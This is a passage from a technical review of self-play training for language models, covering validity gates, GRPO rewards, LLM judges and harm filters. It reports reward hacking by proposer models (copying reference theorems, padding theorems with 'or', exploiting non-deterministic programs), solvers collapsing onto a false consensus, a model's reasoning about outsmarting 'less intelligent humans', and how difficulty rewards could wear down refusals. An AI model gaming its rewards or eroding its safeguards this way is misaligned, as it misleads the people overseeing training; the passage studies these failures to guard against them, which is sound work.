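
Such a program therefore passes a two-run check half the time. Absolute Zero uses two runs, to save computing time.

| What the program returns | Passes 2 runs | Passes 5 runs | Passes 10 runs |
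|---|---|---|---|
| One of four values, equally often | 25% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| One of two values, equally often | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Usually one value, another 1% of the time | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Programs of the last kind are the hardest to catch, but they do little damage. When one passes two runs, the recorded output is the unusual value only about once in 10,000 times. In Avida, by contrast, organisms that rarely showed their speed still gained from it.

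The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. The code for this check in Zhao and colleagues' paper calls the program twice within one Python process. Python can order a set of words differently each time it starts, but it keeps that order until it exits. A program that returns the first word of a set could therefore return the same word in every run of the check and a different word after Python restarts. Extra runs in the same process would never reveal this, just as repeating Avida's test would not have caught the organisms that halted on its fixed inputs. Starting a new process for each run would make the test conditions vary as they do in use.

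A program that passes the checks by luck can also affect later training, because the system keeps up to 16,384 programs and does not check them again. It shows some to the proposer as examples and uses others to fill later batches of practice tasks.

### Valid tasks with little in them

A task can also pass every check and be nearly worthless. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by asking the proposer to build new programs from earlier ones they had chosen, and discarded any new program that didn't use them. The proposer often responded with a program f that just returned the result of the earlier program g. This program ran, gave consistent outputs and used g, but it was no harder than g. The team suggested penalizing programs for which f and g give the same result, but a program that returned g(x) + 1 would escape that penalty.

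Some programs contained global variables that gave away the answer. Zhao and colleagues removed these variables automatically, but performance fell, so they put the variables back. They suggest that the proposer couldn't learn properly from rewards for programs that the system had altered afterwards, and that the solver may benefit from reasoning its way to an answer it can already see.

The method worked despite these flaws. It raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model, already trained on code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. This was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained on curated questions by a similar method. Training the proposer contributed little of the benefit. Starting from a general model that scored 39.8, the full method reached 46.8, and training only the solver reached 45.4. The team also tested the method without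 some types of task and without the example tasks, but not without the validity checks.

### How GRPO uses rewards

Testing a system without these checks shows how much damage bad tasks can do, and the damage depends on how training uses the rewards. Many systems use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training favours it, as

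Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Older methods usually train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

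If all the answers earn the same reward, the formula gives 0/0, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. In practice the advantages are zero, so the rewards give no reason to change the model. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of this for a group of G answers that each succeed with probability p:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

With groups of 16 answers, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time produces no signal in 85% of groups. This falls to 19% at a success rate of 10%, and to almost zero at 50%. Most attempts at very hard tasks are therefore wasted, even if the tasks are valid.

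GRPO uses only the relative sizes of the rewards in a group, so it cannot detect wrong rewards. If the recorded answer is an accident of one random run, training reinforces guesses that happen to match it as strongly as it would reinforce correct reasoning. Absolute Zero used a related method with the same weakness. It compares each reward with the average for all tasks of the same type, rather than with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

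### Training with and without the gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open four-billion-parameter model, with the gate on and with it off. The model played both roles and was trained using GRPO in groups of 16 answers. The main task was to predict the output of a Python program. The gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal that the system could parse entered the pool.

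They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward was based either on whether its answer matched the interpreter's output or on agreement, the share of the 16 answers that matched the one being scored. An answer that 12 of the 16 shared earned 0.75, whether or not it was correct. The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate in eight attempts, judged against either the interpreter's output or the answer the proposer had claimed was right.

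The second task used a toy language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y)) means "if x is greater than y, return x − y, otherwise return x × y". Every valid expression returns a single whole number that depends only on x and y. The model had presumably never seen the language, so habits from its earlier training could not explain the results.

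Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the toy language.

| Proposer's reward checks against | Solver's reward checks against | Gate | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Other answers | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Other answers | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
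| Own claim | Interpreter | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Other answers | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Other answers | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, for every reward that the team tested both with and without the gate, models learned with the gate and failed completely without it. The models trained with the gate also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, while those trained without it got worse at both. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stable training and that no reward is enough without one. They did not test the eighth combination, which used the gate with a proposer that relied on its own claims and a solver checked by the interpreter.

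The paper reports no repeated training runs, so its small differences may be due to chance. The gap on the Python task is far too large to be chance, and it appears in all seven runs. The toy-language results are less clear. Each score comes from 150 test questions, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of about 0.04. The test can't distinguish the 0.58 that one run reached without the gate from the 0.60 that another reached with it.

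### Two routes to collapse

When the reward measures agreement, the solver can maximize it by always giving the same answer. Suppose the correct answer is 9, but 12 of 16 answers are 7 and only four are 9. The wrong answers earn 0.75 each and the correct ones 0.25, so GRPO gives the wrong ones an advantage of 0.58 and the correct ones −1.73, and training makes the correct answer less likely. Once all 16 answers agree, the advantages are zero, so the reward can't correct the error. In the ungated Python runs with this reward, the difference between the solver's average reward and its true accuracy reached almost 1, the maximum, within about 200 steps.

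The gate does not remove this incentive, since a solver that answered 7 to every valid question would also earn the full reward. The gate probably helps because the solver can give consistent answers about a valid program by working out the answer, which is the same every time. An invalid program has no answer to work out, so the solver's answers can agree only on a stock reply, which it may then start giving to valid questions as well. Pu and colleagues report that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, invalid tasks earned higher rewards than valid ones. The reward therefore increased the influence of the bad data.

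The other route affects solvers whose answers the interpreter checks. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on the order of a set, how decimal numbers were displayed, or side effects of running the code. The interpreter's answer to such a program is partly arbitrary, so correct reasoning may earn no reward. The proposer's reward may have encouraged these programs, because a task the solver can't get right earns more than one it can. An uninformative reward explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. The solver may have learned habits from the broken tasks that made it fail ordinary ones.

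The toy language closes the second route without the gate's testing, because its programs can't have ambiguous outputs. When trained in this language without the gate, solvers checked by the interpreter stayed near their starting accuracy, but solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

Pu and colleagues also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed sooner if the interpreter checked the proposer's tasks. They suggest that the checked proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made the solver's answers converge more easily. They compared only one run of each kind. The effect may not be general, because in the toy language the run with the checked proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

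### Letting some invalid programs through

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate has to be by giving each program that failed it a fixed chance, the leak rate, of entering the pool anyway. They trained with seven leak rates from 0 to 1, using the rewards in the last row of the table.

In-domain accuracy, measured on predicting outputs, fell only from 0.674 to 0.651 as the leak rate rose from 0 to 0.20, but it was 0.004 at a leak rate of 0.40. A mixed average that also covered other, easier questions was 0.619 without any leak and 0.329 at a leak rate of 0.40. Because the average before training was 0.313, comparing only the averages before and after training at that leak rate would suggest that training had helped a little, although the model had lost almost all its ability on the task it was practising.

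The problem was visible earlier in the training data. With no leak, the solver's reward exceeded its true accuracy by 0.16. At a leak rate of 0.05, the difference was 0.44, though in-domain accuracy had hardly changed. A builder with an interpreter can calculate this difference even if the reward ignores the interpreter's output.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on how many proposals are bad as well as on the leak rate, so a leak rate of 0.20 is not a safe limit for other systems. The number of bad proposals can change during training, because the admitted tasks influence what the proposer writes next. Pu and colleagues think this feedback explains why training collapsed at a lower error rate than theory predicts for a fixed set of tasks.

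The leaks were also random, so no particular kind of invalid program was more likely to pass, and the proposer could not exploit them. It could exploit a real weakness in a gate, such as doing both runs in one process. A random leak of 5% may therefore do much less harm than a systematic one that starts at 5%.

### When almost nothing new gets in

The strict gate produced the highest accuracy, but learning eventually stopped. Late in the run without leaks, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool. In the run where the interpreter checked both roles, the solver learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving.

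The system checked validity and also accepted only tasks within a certain range of difficulty. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to this difficulty rule. If the validity check had been excluding the other 99% of proposals, a leak rate of 0.20 should have let in about a fifth of them, but the share admitted stayed flat as the leak rate rose to 0.20. This is reasonable evidence for their explanation but not proof, because a program that leaked past the validity check could still have failed the difficulty rule.

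The team also tried relaxing the gate after the model had learned from clean data, training with no leak for 150 steps and then with a leak rate of 0.05. Until step 400, accuracy matched that of a run with a strict gate throughout. At step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict gate, and at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686.

Pu and colleagues infer that relaxing the gate does not help even once training is stable. But the run that had a leak rate of 0.05 from the start averaged 0.668 in its late stage, far better than the run that began clean. Either a late leak does more damage than an early one, or results vary a lot from run to run, and we can't tell which without repeated runs. The experiment gives no reason to relax the gate, but it doesn't reliably measure how much harm relaxing it does. Pu and colleagues recommend tackling the shortage in other ways, such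 as occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### Tasks that change their surroundings

A short program is easy to check by running it twice, because both runs can start from the same conditions. Tasks in which an agent changes its surroundings need a different check. Liu and colleagues' Explorer-Zero generates tasks in simulated households, science experiments and everyday apps. The proposer explores, then carries out the task it is proposing. The system saves the resulting state, resets the environment, and rewards the solver for reaching the same state. Every saved goal is therefore reachable, just as each fraction puzzle that Smith, Andersen and colleagues generated came with a solution.

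The written description may still not match the goal. A rule-based filter requires every object or app in the description to have appeared while the proposer was acting, but it checks only the names. If the proposer opened a fridge and left an apple on the table, the description "put the apple in the fridge" would pass. A solver that followed it would end in the wrong state and earn no reward for completing the task.

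Explorer-Zero also rewards the proposer for each subtask it declares, and treats two subtasks as duplicates only if they changed the environment in the same way and more than 60% of the words in their descriptions overlap. The descriptions "Pick up the apple" and "take apple from table" share one word out of seven, so they would count as separate subtasks even if they described the same change. The paper's results show that the tasks are still useful. On the app tasks, an agent trained on them succeeded 59.67% of the time, compared with 62.65% for one trained on human-written tasks.

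Execution could also check generated software-repair tasks. Suppose a proposer inserts a bug into working software, and the gate keeps the task only if a test passes before the change and fails after it. A test that fails at random half the time would meet this condition in a quarter of cases, even if the proposer had changed nothing. Requiring three passes before the change and three failures after it would reduce this to one case in 64. The proposer could still get a task through the gate by deleting a file the test needs, which would make a valid task with a trivial repair.

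These checks establish that a task has a definite answer or a reachable goal, but not that it is safe to practise. A program that tries every password in a list until one works can run without errors, avoid the forbidden packages and give the same output twice. The checks also don't cover the model's reasoning about the task, which Zhao and colleagues found troubling in a few cases.

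## Language models that judge generated tasks for validity and harm

Running a program shows its output, but not whether a solver would learn anything useful by working out that output. No program can directly check whether a task is meaningful, relevant to a goal, interesting or harmful, so builders ask a language model, called a judge, to decide.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) describe a system with no language model judging whether the generated questions are valid or harmful. The proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems. For that topic, the solver earns a reward when its answer matches the most common one among several attempts. They acknowledge that nothing ensures the questions are reasonable, safe, relevant or interesting, and suggest prompting a language model to filter or score them.

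A judge can filter out a task before the solver trains on it, or it can score the task, which changes only the proposer's reward.

In OMNI-EPIC (2024), Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues had a language model invent tasks for a simulated robot and write the code for each environment. A separate language model call compared each new task with the most similar earlier ones, and the system discarded the task if it wasn't interestingly different. AC/DC's novelty check works in much the same way. Trivial changes can satisfy a numerical measure of novelty, as they did in Lehman and Stanley's open maze, but a language model may have learned from human writing which differences people care about.

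### Provable theorems that taught little

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested a scoring judge over a run of more than 200 rounds. They wanted to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems written in Lean, a language in which a compiler can check every proof. Copies of one seven-billion-parameter model, already trained to write Lean proofs, served as proposer, solver and judge. Each round has four steps:

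1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes an easier theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward for each new theorem.

If s is the share of attempts that succeeded and g is the judge's score, the reward is

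(1 − s) × g.

The reward is zero if no attempt succeeded, or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch.

The team also ran the system without g, so that only the solve rate mattered. After about four million attempts by the model, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could prove. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets, and more than 80% contained an "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The theorems the solver trained on were valid, since Lean had accepted proofs of them. But although this solver had more material to train on than the one in the run with the judge, it proved fewer targets.

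The proposer probably uses "or" because such a theorem is true if any one of its parts is. If the solver can prove 30% of the proposer's statements, a single statement has a 30% chance of earning a reward, while five independent ones joined by "or" have an 83% chance. The solver also has to work out which part to prove, so some of its attempts fail, which keeps the reward high. Practice on these theorems may do little to help the solver prove targets that contain no "or".

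### A score with a rejection rule inside it

The judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide, sees the target and the new theorem. It rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. The score is

g = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. These examples apply the formula to four imaginary theorems.

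| New theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and directly useful | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Useful, but fairly complex and with a needless premise | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Useful, but with unrelated parts joined by "or" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of a simple target with the variables renamed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Without the exception, the third theorem would score 4, the same as the second. The exception prevents relevance from making up for a convoluted conclusion.

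The copy scores 3 because it is simple, although the judge's instructions give copies the lowest relevance rating. Copying still gets little reward, because the proposer works from targets that the solver has not proved. A copy is as hard as the original, so its solve rate will usually be zero. The reward multiplies the two terms, so a theorem must do reasonably well on both.

Multiplying the terms also makes the judge's score useless if the other term is nearly always zero. The team trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The solver's attempts at a theorem soon became almost identical, so they tended to all succeed or all fail. Few theorems then earned any reward, and the proposer didn't learn.

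The judge's score affects only the proposer's reward. If the solver proves a convoluted theorem in one attempt out of eight, it trains on that proof even if the judge gave the theorem a zero. The zero only discourages the proposer from generating similar theorems in later rounds.

### How much the judge contributed

Bailey and colleagues compared methods by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. The curve's ceiling estimates the share that the solver would approach with unlimited computing time. The full method's ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

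| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No judge | estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer not trained | worse than without the judge, better than ordinary training |
| Proposer not shown the targets, no judge | no better than ordinary training |

Most of the gain therefore came from showing the proposer the targets and training it, not from the judge. When the team refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. If both ceilings are that uncertain, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Refitting one run also can't show how much results vary between runs. But the run with the judge was ahead at every point in training, which is firmer evidence that the judge helped than the extrapolation is.

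The evidence for the whole method is stronger. Ordinary training left 1,346 targets unsolved after four million attempts. The full method solved almost 10% of those, though it had made eight million attempts by then. In the rounds before it solved a target, the solver trained on more and more of the theorems the proposer had written for that target, as one would expect if those theorems helped.

The version with an untrained proposer couldn't drift into convoluted theorems, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote. That left less useful practice, and training came to resemble ordinary training on the targets. Freezing the generator protects against reward exploitation but also limits how far the search can go.

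### Human judgement in the judge's prompt

Bailey and colleagues developed the judge's instructions by doing a long test run, reading the theorems it produced, and telling the judge to mark down theorems with the flaws they found. The final instructions specifically mention conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", so the low share of such conclusions in the main run mainly shows that the judge followed its instructions and the proposer responded. The number of targets solved is better evidence that the theorems improved, because the judge's score did not depend on it.

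Like Smith and Mateas's lists of ways a maze can be too easy, this procedure depends on someone noticing each flaw. A proposer in a longer run may find flaws that did not occur in the test run.

The judge also needed training, because the original model gave its ratings in a usable format only 54.7% of the time. Training it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini raised this to over 99%, though a well-formatted rating can still be wrong.

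The team then kept the judge fixed. A fixed judge can't gradually adapt to the proposer, but the proposer can keep searching until it finds something the judge overrates, as evolution did with the digit classifier. The average score was high throughout. Such an exploit could also produce high scores, but the solver kept proving new targets. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed judge to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the most helpful intermediate theorems change as the solver improves. They suggest training the judge to give higher scores to theorems that quickly lead to a solved target. This would tie its scores to results, but the system would then have another changing part.

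A separate model had already filtered the target theorems, most of which software had translated from ordinary mathematical text into Lean. Translation errors can make a theorem false, so a theorem-proving model first made eight attempts to prove the negation of each theorem. The team removed any theorem whose negation the model proved, but a theorem could still be false if all eight attempts failed. The team then sampled 5,000 of the remaining theorems, asked GPT-5 mini whether each one was provable, and removed those it judged unprovable. This left 3,323 theorems, so GPT-5 mini rejected about a third of the sample.

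GPT-5 mini could reject provable theorems or accept false ones, and the team gives no error rate for it. Rejecting a provable theorem did little harm, because there were plenty of others. But any false theorem it accepted would be impossible to solve, so the filter's errors may account for part of the gap between the 67.1% ceiling and 100%.

### Checking a question against the proposer's sources

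A model can check a task more reliably when it has a known answer to compare with. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used known answers in this way while training an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, runs several searches, and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The solver sees only the question and runs its own searches. The proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate, so it could earn the maximum by writing questions that don't match their answers.

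Simple rules first remove questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching. The model then tries to answer each remaining question from the documents the proposer found, without searching. If it doesn't give the intended answer, the system rejects the question. The model therefore doesn't have to rate the question's quality.

The proposer could still produce a bad question that passes the check. If its searches returned five biographies, it could generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The question has a definite answer among the five documents, but a solver that can search all of Wikipedia cannot determine which five people the question refers to. The judge's answer would be correct for the documents it was given, so running the judge again would not catch the problem.

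Lu and colleagues made the test more like actual use by adding documents from unrelated questions. If the unrelated documents include the biography of someone born earlier, the judge gives a different answer and the question fails. Suppose that all the added documents are biographies and that each person is equally likely to be the oldest. With m added documents, the intended answer remains correct with probability

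5/(5 + m).

The bad question would still pass 56% of the time with four added documents and 42% of the time with seven. The real figures are probably higher, because many of the added documents won't be biographies. The remedy makes this trick less rewarding but doesn't eliminate it.

The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model with different versions of the check and measured its accuracy on other questions.

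| Check on generated questions | General questions | Questions that need several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| With 1 unrelated document | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Every version of the check helped considerably with general questions. On questions that need several steps, only the version with four documents was clearly better than no check. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline at seven documents to the judge becoming confused and rejecting good questions. The results don't change smoothly with the number of documents, so the evidence for having a check is stronger than the evidence for using exactly four.

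Unlike the judge for theorems, this judge changes during training, because the same model proposes, solves and judges the questions. As the model learns more, it may accept questions that it would have rejected earlier, or answer from memory instead of using the documents.

### A proposer that copied its reference tasks

An alternative to a judge of relevance is to calculate how useful a task would be. *CompassPlay* (2026) did this with the same 3,323 theorems and the same base model. Each training example pushes a model's parameters in a direction described by a gradient. If a new theorem and a reference theorem push the solver's parameters in the same direction, they probably exercise similar skills. The proposer's reward was the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

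The reference was a theorem that the solver had already proved. The proposer saw it when writing a new theorem, and learned to repeat it. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems that qualified for a reward were close copies of their reference. An audit of the 39th round found that 77.5% were identical to their reference except for the names. With a reward based only on difficulty, close copies fell below 1% by the 40th round.

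The remedy multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols and words that both statements contain, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has a J of 1, so it receives no reward. The share of close copies then stayed below 0.5% from the 60th round to the 150th.

This overlap compares wording, so it can miss copies that only change the names. The statements a + b = b + a and x + y = y + x express the same theorem, but they share only two of their six distinct symbols, so J is one third and the copy keeps two thirds of its reward. In an audit of the 40th round, the overlap measure flagged 1.5% of theorems as close copies, but 4.5% were nearly identical to their reference once the auditors had standardized the names. The measure had thus missed at least two thirds of these near-copies. Standardizing the names before calculating the overlap would catch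 them without a language model.

Preventing copies wasn't enough to make the theorems useful. The comparison below shows how many more targets each version solved, on average, than a version with a reward based on difficulty. Each version was run once.

| Proposer's reward | Extra targets solved |
|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients | +3.1 |
| Difference in wording | −7.9 |
| Both multiplied together | +13.6 |

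A separate experiment on programming tasks needed no rule against copying because the proposer's prompt didn't include the reference problems. Bailey and colleagues did show their proposer its targets, but the solver couldn't yet prove them. Copying becomes attractive when the proposer can see the reference problem and the solver can already solve it.

### Harmless text, harmful practice

These judges and rules check whether a task is relevant, clear, answerable or new, but not whether it is harmful. Absolute Zero also had no harm filter. While designing a program, a version based on the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that self-training without human data may still need oversight, and that researchers should work on making it safer.

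A few such passages are weak evidence of danger. The proposer's job was to write programs whose output is hard to predict, and the wording may exaggerate that goal. But the passage was in the model's reasoning, so a judge that saw only the finished program would have found an ordinary puzzle.

A task can also teach a harmful skill without containing dangerous information. Suppose a program checks whether a licence key is genuine, and the solver has to find a key that the program accepts. Finding an input that produces a given output is one of Absolute Zero's standard exercises, but a solver that practises on thousands of these licence checkers may become good at forging keys for real software. A judge that reads one task at a time can't detect this, because the harm comes from the accumulated skill. Rejecting every task of this kind would also remove a useful exercise in reasoning backwards.

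Validity problems tend to show up in the results. When the theorems became convoluted, the solver proved fewer targets, and when invalid programs entered the pool in Pu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed. But if a solver learns a harmful skill from valid tasks, its success rate rises and training appears to be going well, so someone has to test for the skill separately.

Rewards based on difficulty could even favour harmful tasks. Suppose a solver can easily do a harmful task but refuses half the time because of its earlier safety training. Its success rate is 50%, so a proposer whose reward depends on that rate gets the same reward as it would for a difficult but learnable task. It would get almost no reward for an easy harmless task. Training then reinforces the solver's successful attempts, which are the ones where it didn't refuse. Self-training could therefore weaken a model's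 safeguards even if its designers intended no harm, though this is an inference from how the rewards work and not an experimental result.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that self-generated practice can amplify unsafe behaviour or contain too few examples of rare harms. They recommend testing models on fixed external safety benchmarks when the training tasks keep changing.

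### What it would take to test a harm filter

None of the long runs described here measured how many harmful tasks a filter missed or how many harmless ones it rejected, so they provide no evidence about whether a harm filter would keep working as the proposer changed.

A harm filter would have to be a gate that removes harmful tasks before the solver trains on them. In Bailey and colleagues' setup, the solver could still train on a harmful task that the judge had scored zero. Training on one convoluted theorem wastes only a little computing time, but a builder may not want the solver to practise a dangerous task even once.

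A gate also influences the proposer, even when rejected tasks carry no penalty. In Search Self-play, for example, the proposer trains only on questions that pass. If some harmful tasks passed a harm filter and earned high rewards, training would make similar ones more common. The filter's leak rate could then rise, as it did in Avida.

The filter is hard to evaluate because harmful tasks are rare. In a run as long as Bailey and colleagues', the proposer is asked for more than 200,000 tasks. Suppose one in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter misses 5% of the harmful tasks and rejects 1% of the harmless ones.

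| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful tasks | 10 | 190 |
| 199,800 harmless tasks | 197,802 | 1,998 |

Over 90% of the rejected tasks are harmless, so a builder who looked through them might conclude that the filter is too strict and relax it. Only about one in 20,000 admitted tasks is harmful, so a builder who read a few hundred of them would almost certainly find no harmful ones.

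A builder could instead test the filter on, say, 60 harmful tasks that people have written. If it catches them all, its miss rate on tasks like these is probably below 5%, since a filter that missed 5% would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time. But the proposer's tasks may change during training, and the result may not apply to the new ones.

Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator may do well on a fixed benchmark but fail once a model has trained against it, so researchers should test it again after that training. They also suggest reporting how many generated tasks a system rejects as invalid, toxic or near-duplicate. This would reveal sudden changes, but a falling rejection rate could mean either that the proposer had become safer or that the filter was missing more bad tasks.

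To tell these apart, a builder could save admitted and rejected tasks from several stages of the run and have people label a sample from each stage. A second judge from a different family of models could flag suspicious tasks among those admitted, so that people wouldn't have to read 20,000 tasks to find a suspicious one. Because the second judge might miss the same tasks as the first, the builder would also need to test whether the solver has harmful skills and whether it refuses harmful requests, and compare it with a solver trained without the filter.

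## Penalizing violations or rejecting them

Engineers who use evolution to design machine parts and structures must also choose whether to reject a candidate that breaks a rule, as a gate does, or penalize it, as Bailey and colleagues' judge did. Researchers have compared these options on mathematical problems with known answers.

### One limit, three ways to enforce it

Suppose a search is used to maximize a number x, under the rule that x must not exceed 1. The right answer is 1.

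A proportional penalty subtracts r points for each unit above the limit, so a candidate above 1 scores

x − r(x − 1).

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount P for any violation, however large. Rejection discards every candidate above 1.

| x | Proportional penalty, r = 0.8 | Proportional penalty, r = 1.25 | Flat penalty, P = 5 | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.75 | −3 | discarded |
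| 7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 2 | discarded |
| 11 | 3 | −1.5 | 6 | discarded |

Each extra unit of x adds one point and the proportional penalty subtracts r, so that penalty works only if r is greater than 1. The flat penalty works until x exceeds 1 + P, which is 6 in this case. Beyond that, breaking the rule scores more than keeping it. Among candidates that break the rule, a flat penalty also favours those with the largest violations, because it subtracts the same amount from each.

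A rate above 1 is enough here because the score rises steadily with x. If the score were x² and the rate 10, a candidate at 5 would score 25 − 40 = −15, but one at 10 would score 100 − 90 = 10. The penalty fails for any x above 9. A search that takes small steps might never get past 9, because the scores dip between 1 and 9, but a single large mutation could.

In ordinary optimization, the designer may know roughly how much a candidate could gain by breaking a rule and can set a penalty larger than that gain. This is harder in open-ended search, which is meant to keep finding candidates unlike the earlier ones. A penalty that has worked for a long time can fail when the search finds a violation whose gain exceeds it.

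Rejection doesn't have this drawback, but it wastes candidates near the limit. If a parent's x is exactly at the limit of 1 and mutations are equally likely to raise or lower x, half of its offspring are rejected. The waste grows when the best solution lies on several limits at once. In two of the 13 test problems used in Runarsson and Yao's *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (2000), the best solution lies on six limits. If each limit independently excluded half of the offspring, only 1 in 64 would survive.

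Changing how strictly the search enforces the rule does nothing about a violation that the test misses. Suppose the test measures x as 0.5 too low for some candidates. A candidate with an x of 1.5 is then measured at 1.0, so rejection admits it. A penalty deducts nothing, whatever its rate, because the measured violation is zero. If the score still counts the full 1.5, the search will prefer this candidate to one whose x is really 1 under either method.

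### Choosing the size of a penalty

*A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) describes a version of outright rejection, or the "death penalty", in which the program generates new candidates until one meets every constraint. This can take a long time, and the search may get stuck. *A novel metaheuristic method for solving constrained engineering optimization problems* (2017) points out that treating every infeasible candidate as equally bad turns the infeasible region into a plateau, which gives the search no direction.

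A penalty supplies this direction. With several constraints, the usual form is

f(x) − Σ rᵢvᵢ(x),

where f(x) is the candidate's score, vᵢ(x) is the amount by which it violates constraint i, and rᵢ is the weight of that constraint. As with the penalty on program size, the right weights differ from problem to problem.

Runarsson and Yao worked out what a weight does to the ranking of candidates. Suppose that candidate A scores 10 and violates the constraint by 4, while candidate B scores 7 and violates it by 1. They tie when the weight is

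(10 − 7) / (4 − 1) = 1.

A ranks above B only when r is below this critical weight. Every such pair in the population has its own critical weight. If r is below all of them, the constraint has no effect on the ranking, which Runarsson and Yao call underpenalization. If r is above all of them, an infeasible candidate's score hardly matters, which they call overpenalization. A search with too high a weight will probably find a feasible candidate, but that candidate may be poor. The search will also have trouble crossing an infeasible region between two feasible ones, as in the example of the pit and the springboard. The useful weights lie between these extremes and shift as the population changes.

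Some designers therefore vary the weight during the run. They may start with almost no penalty and raise it each generation, so that the search explores freely at first and settles on feasible candidates later. According to Runarsson and Yao, this works well if the best solution without the constraint is close to the best one with it, but if the two are far apart, the lenient early phase leads the search in the wrong direction. The schedule also depends on the run ending. In an open-ended search, a weight that rises forever will eventually pass every critical weight, and the search will overpenalize from then on.

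An adaptive penalty responds to the population instead of the clock, as Poli and McPhee's penalty on program size did. Carlos Coello evolved the penalty weights in a second population alongside the solutions. As *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* presents it, his formula was

f(x) − (w₁ × total violation + w₂ × number of constraints violated),

which combines a proportional penalty with a flat one. The method was meant to spare the user from choosing the weights, but it has four settings of its own that the user has to find by experiment. It is also sensitive to them and takes a lot of computation.

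### Ranking candidates without a weight

Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a way to compare candidates that needs no weights. *Variable Functioning and Its Application to Large Scale Steel Frame Design Optimization* (2022) uses his three rules to design steel frames:

1. Of two feasible candidates, prefer the one with the better score.
2. Prefer a feasible candidate to an infeasible one.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, prefer the one with the smaller violation.

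A single formula can express all three. For a search that maximizes its score, a feasible candidate's fitness is its score f(x), and an infeasible candidate's fitness is

f_min − G(x),

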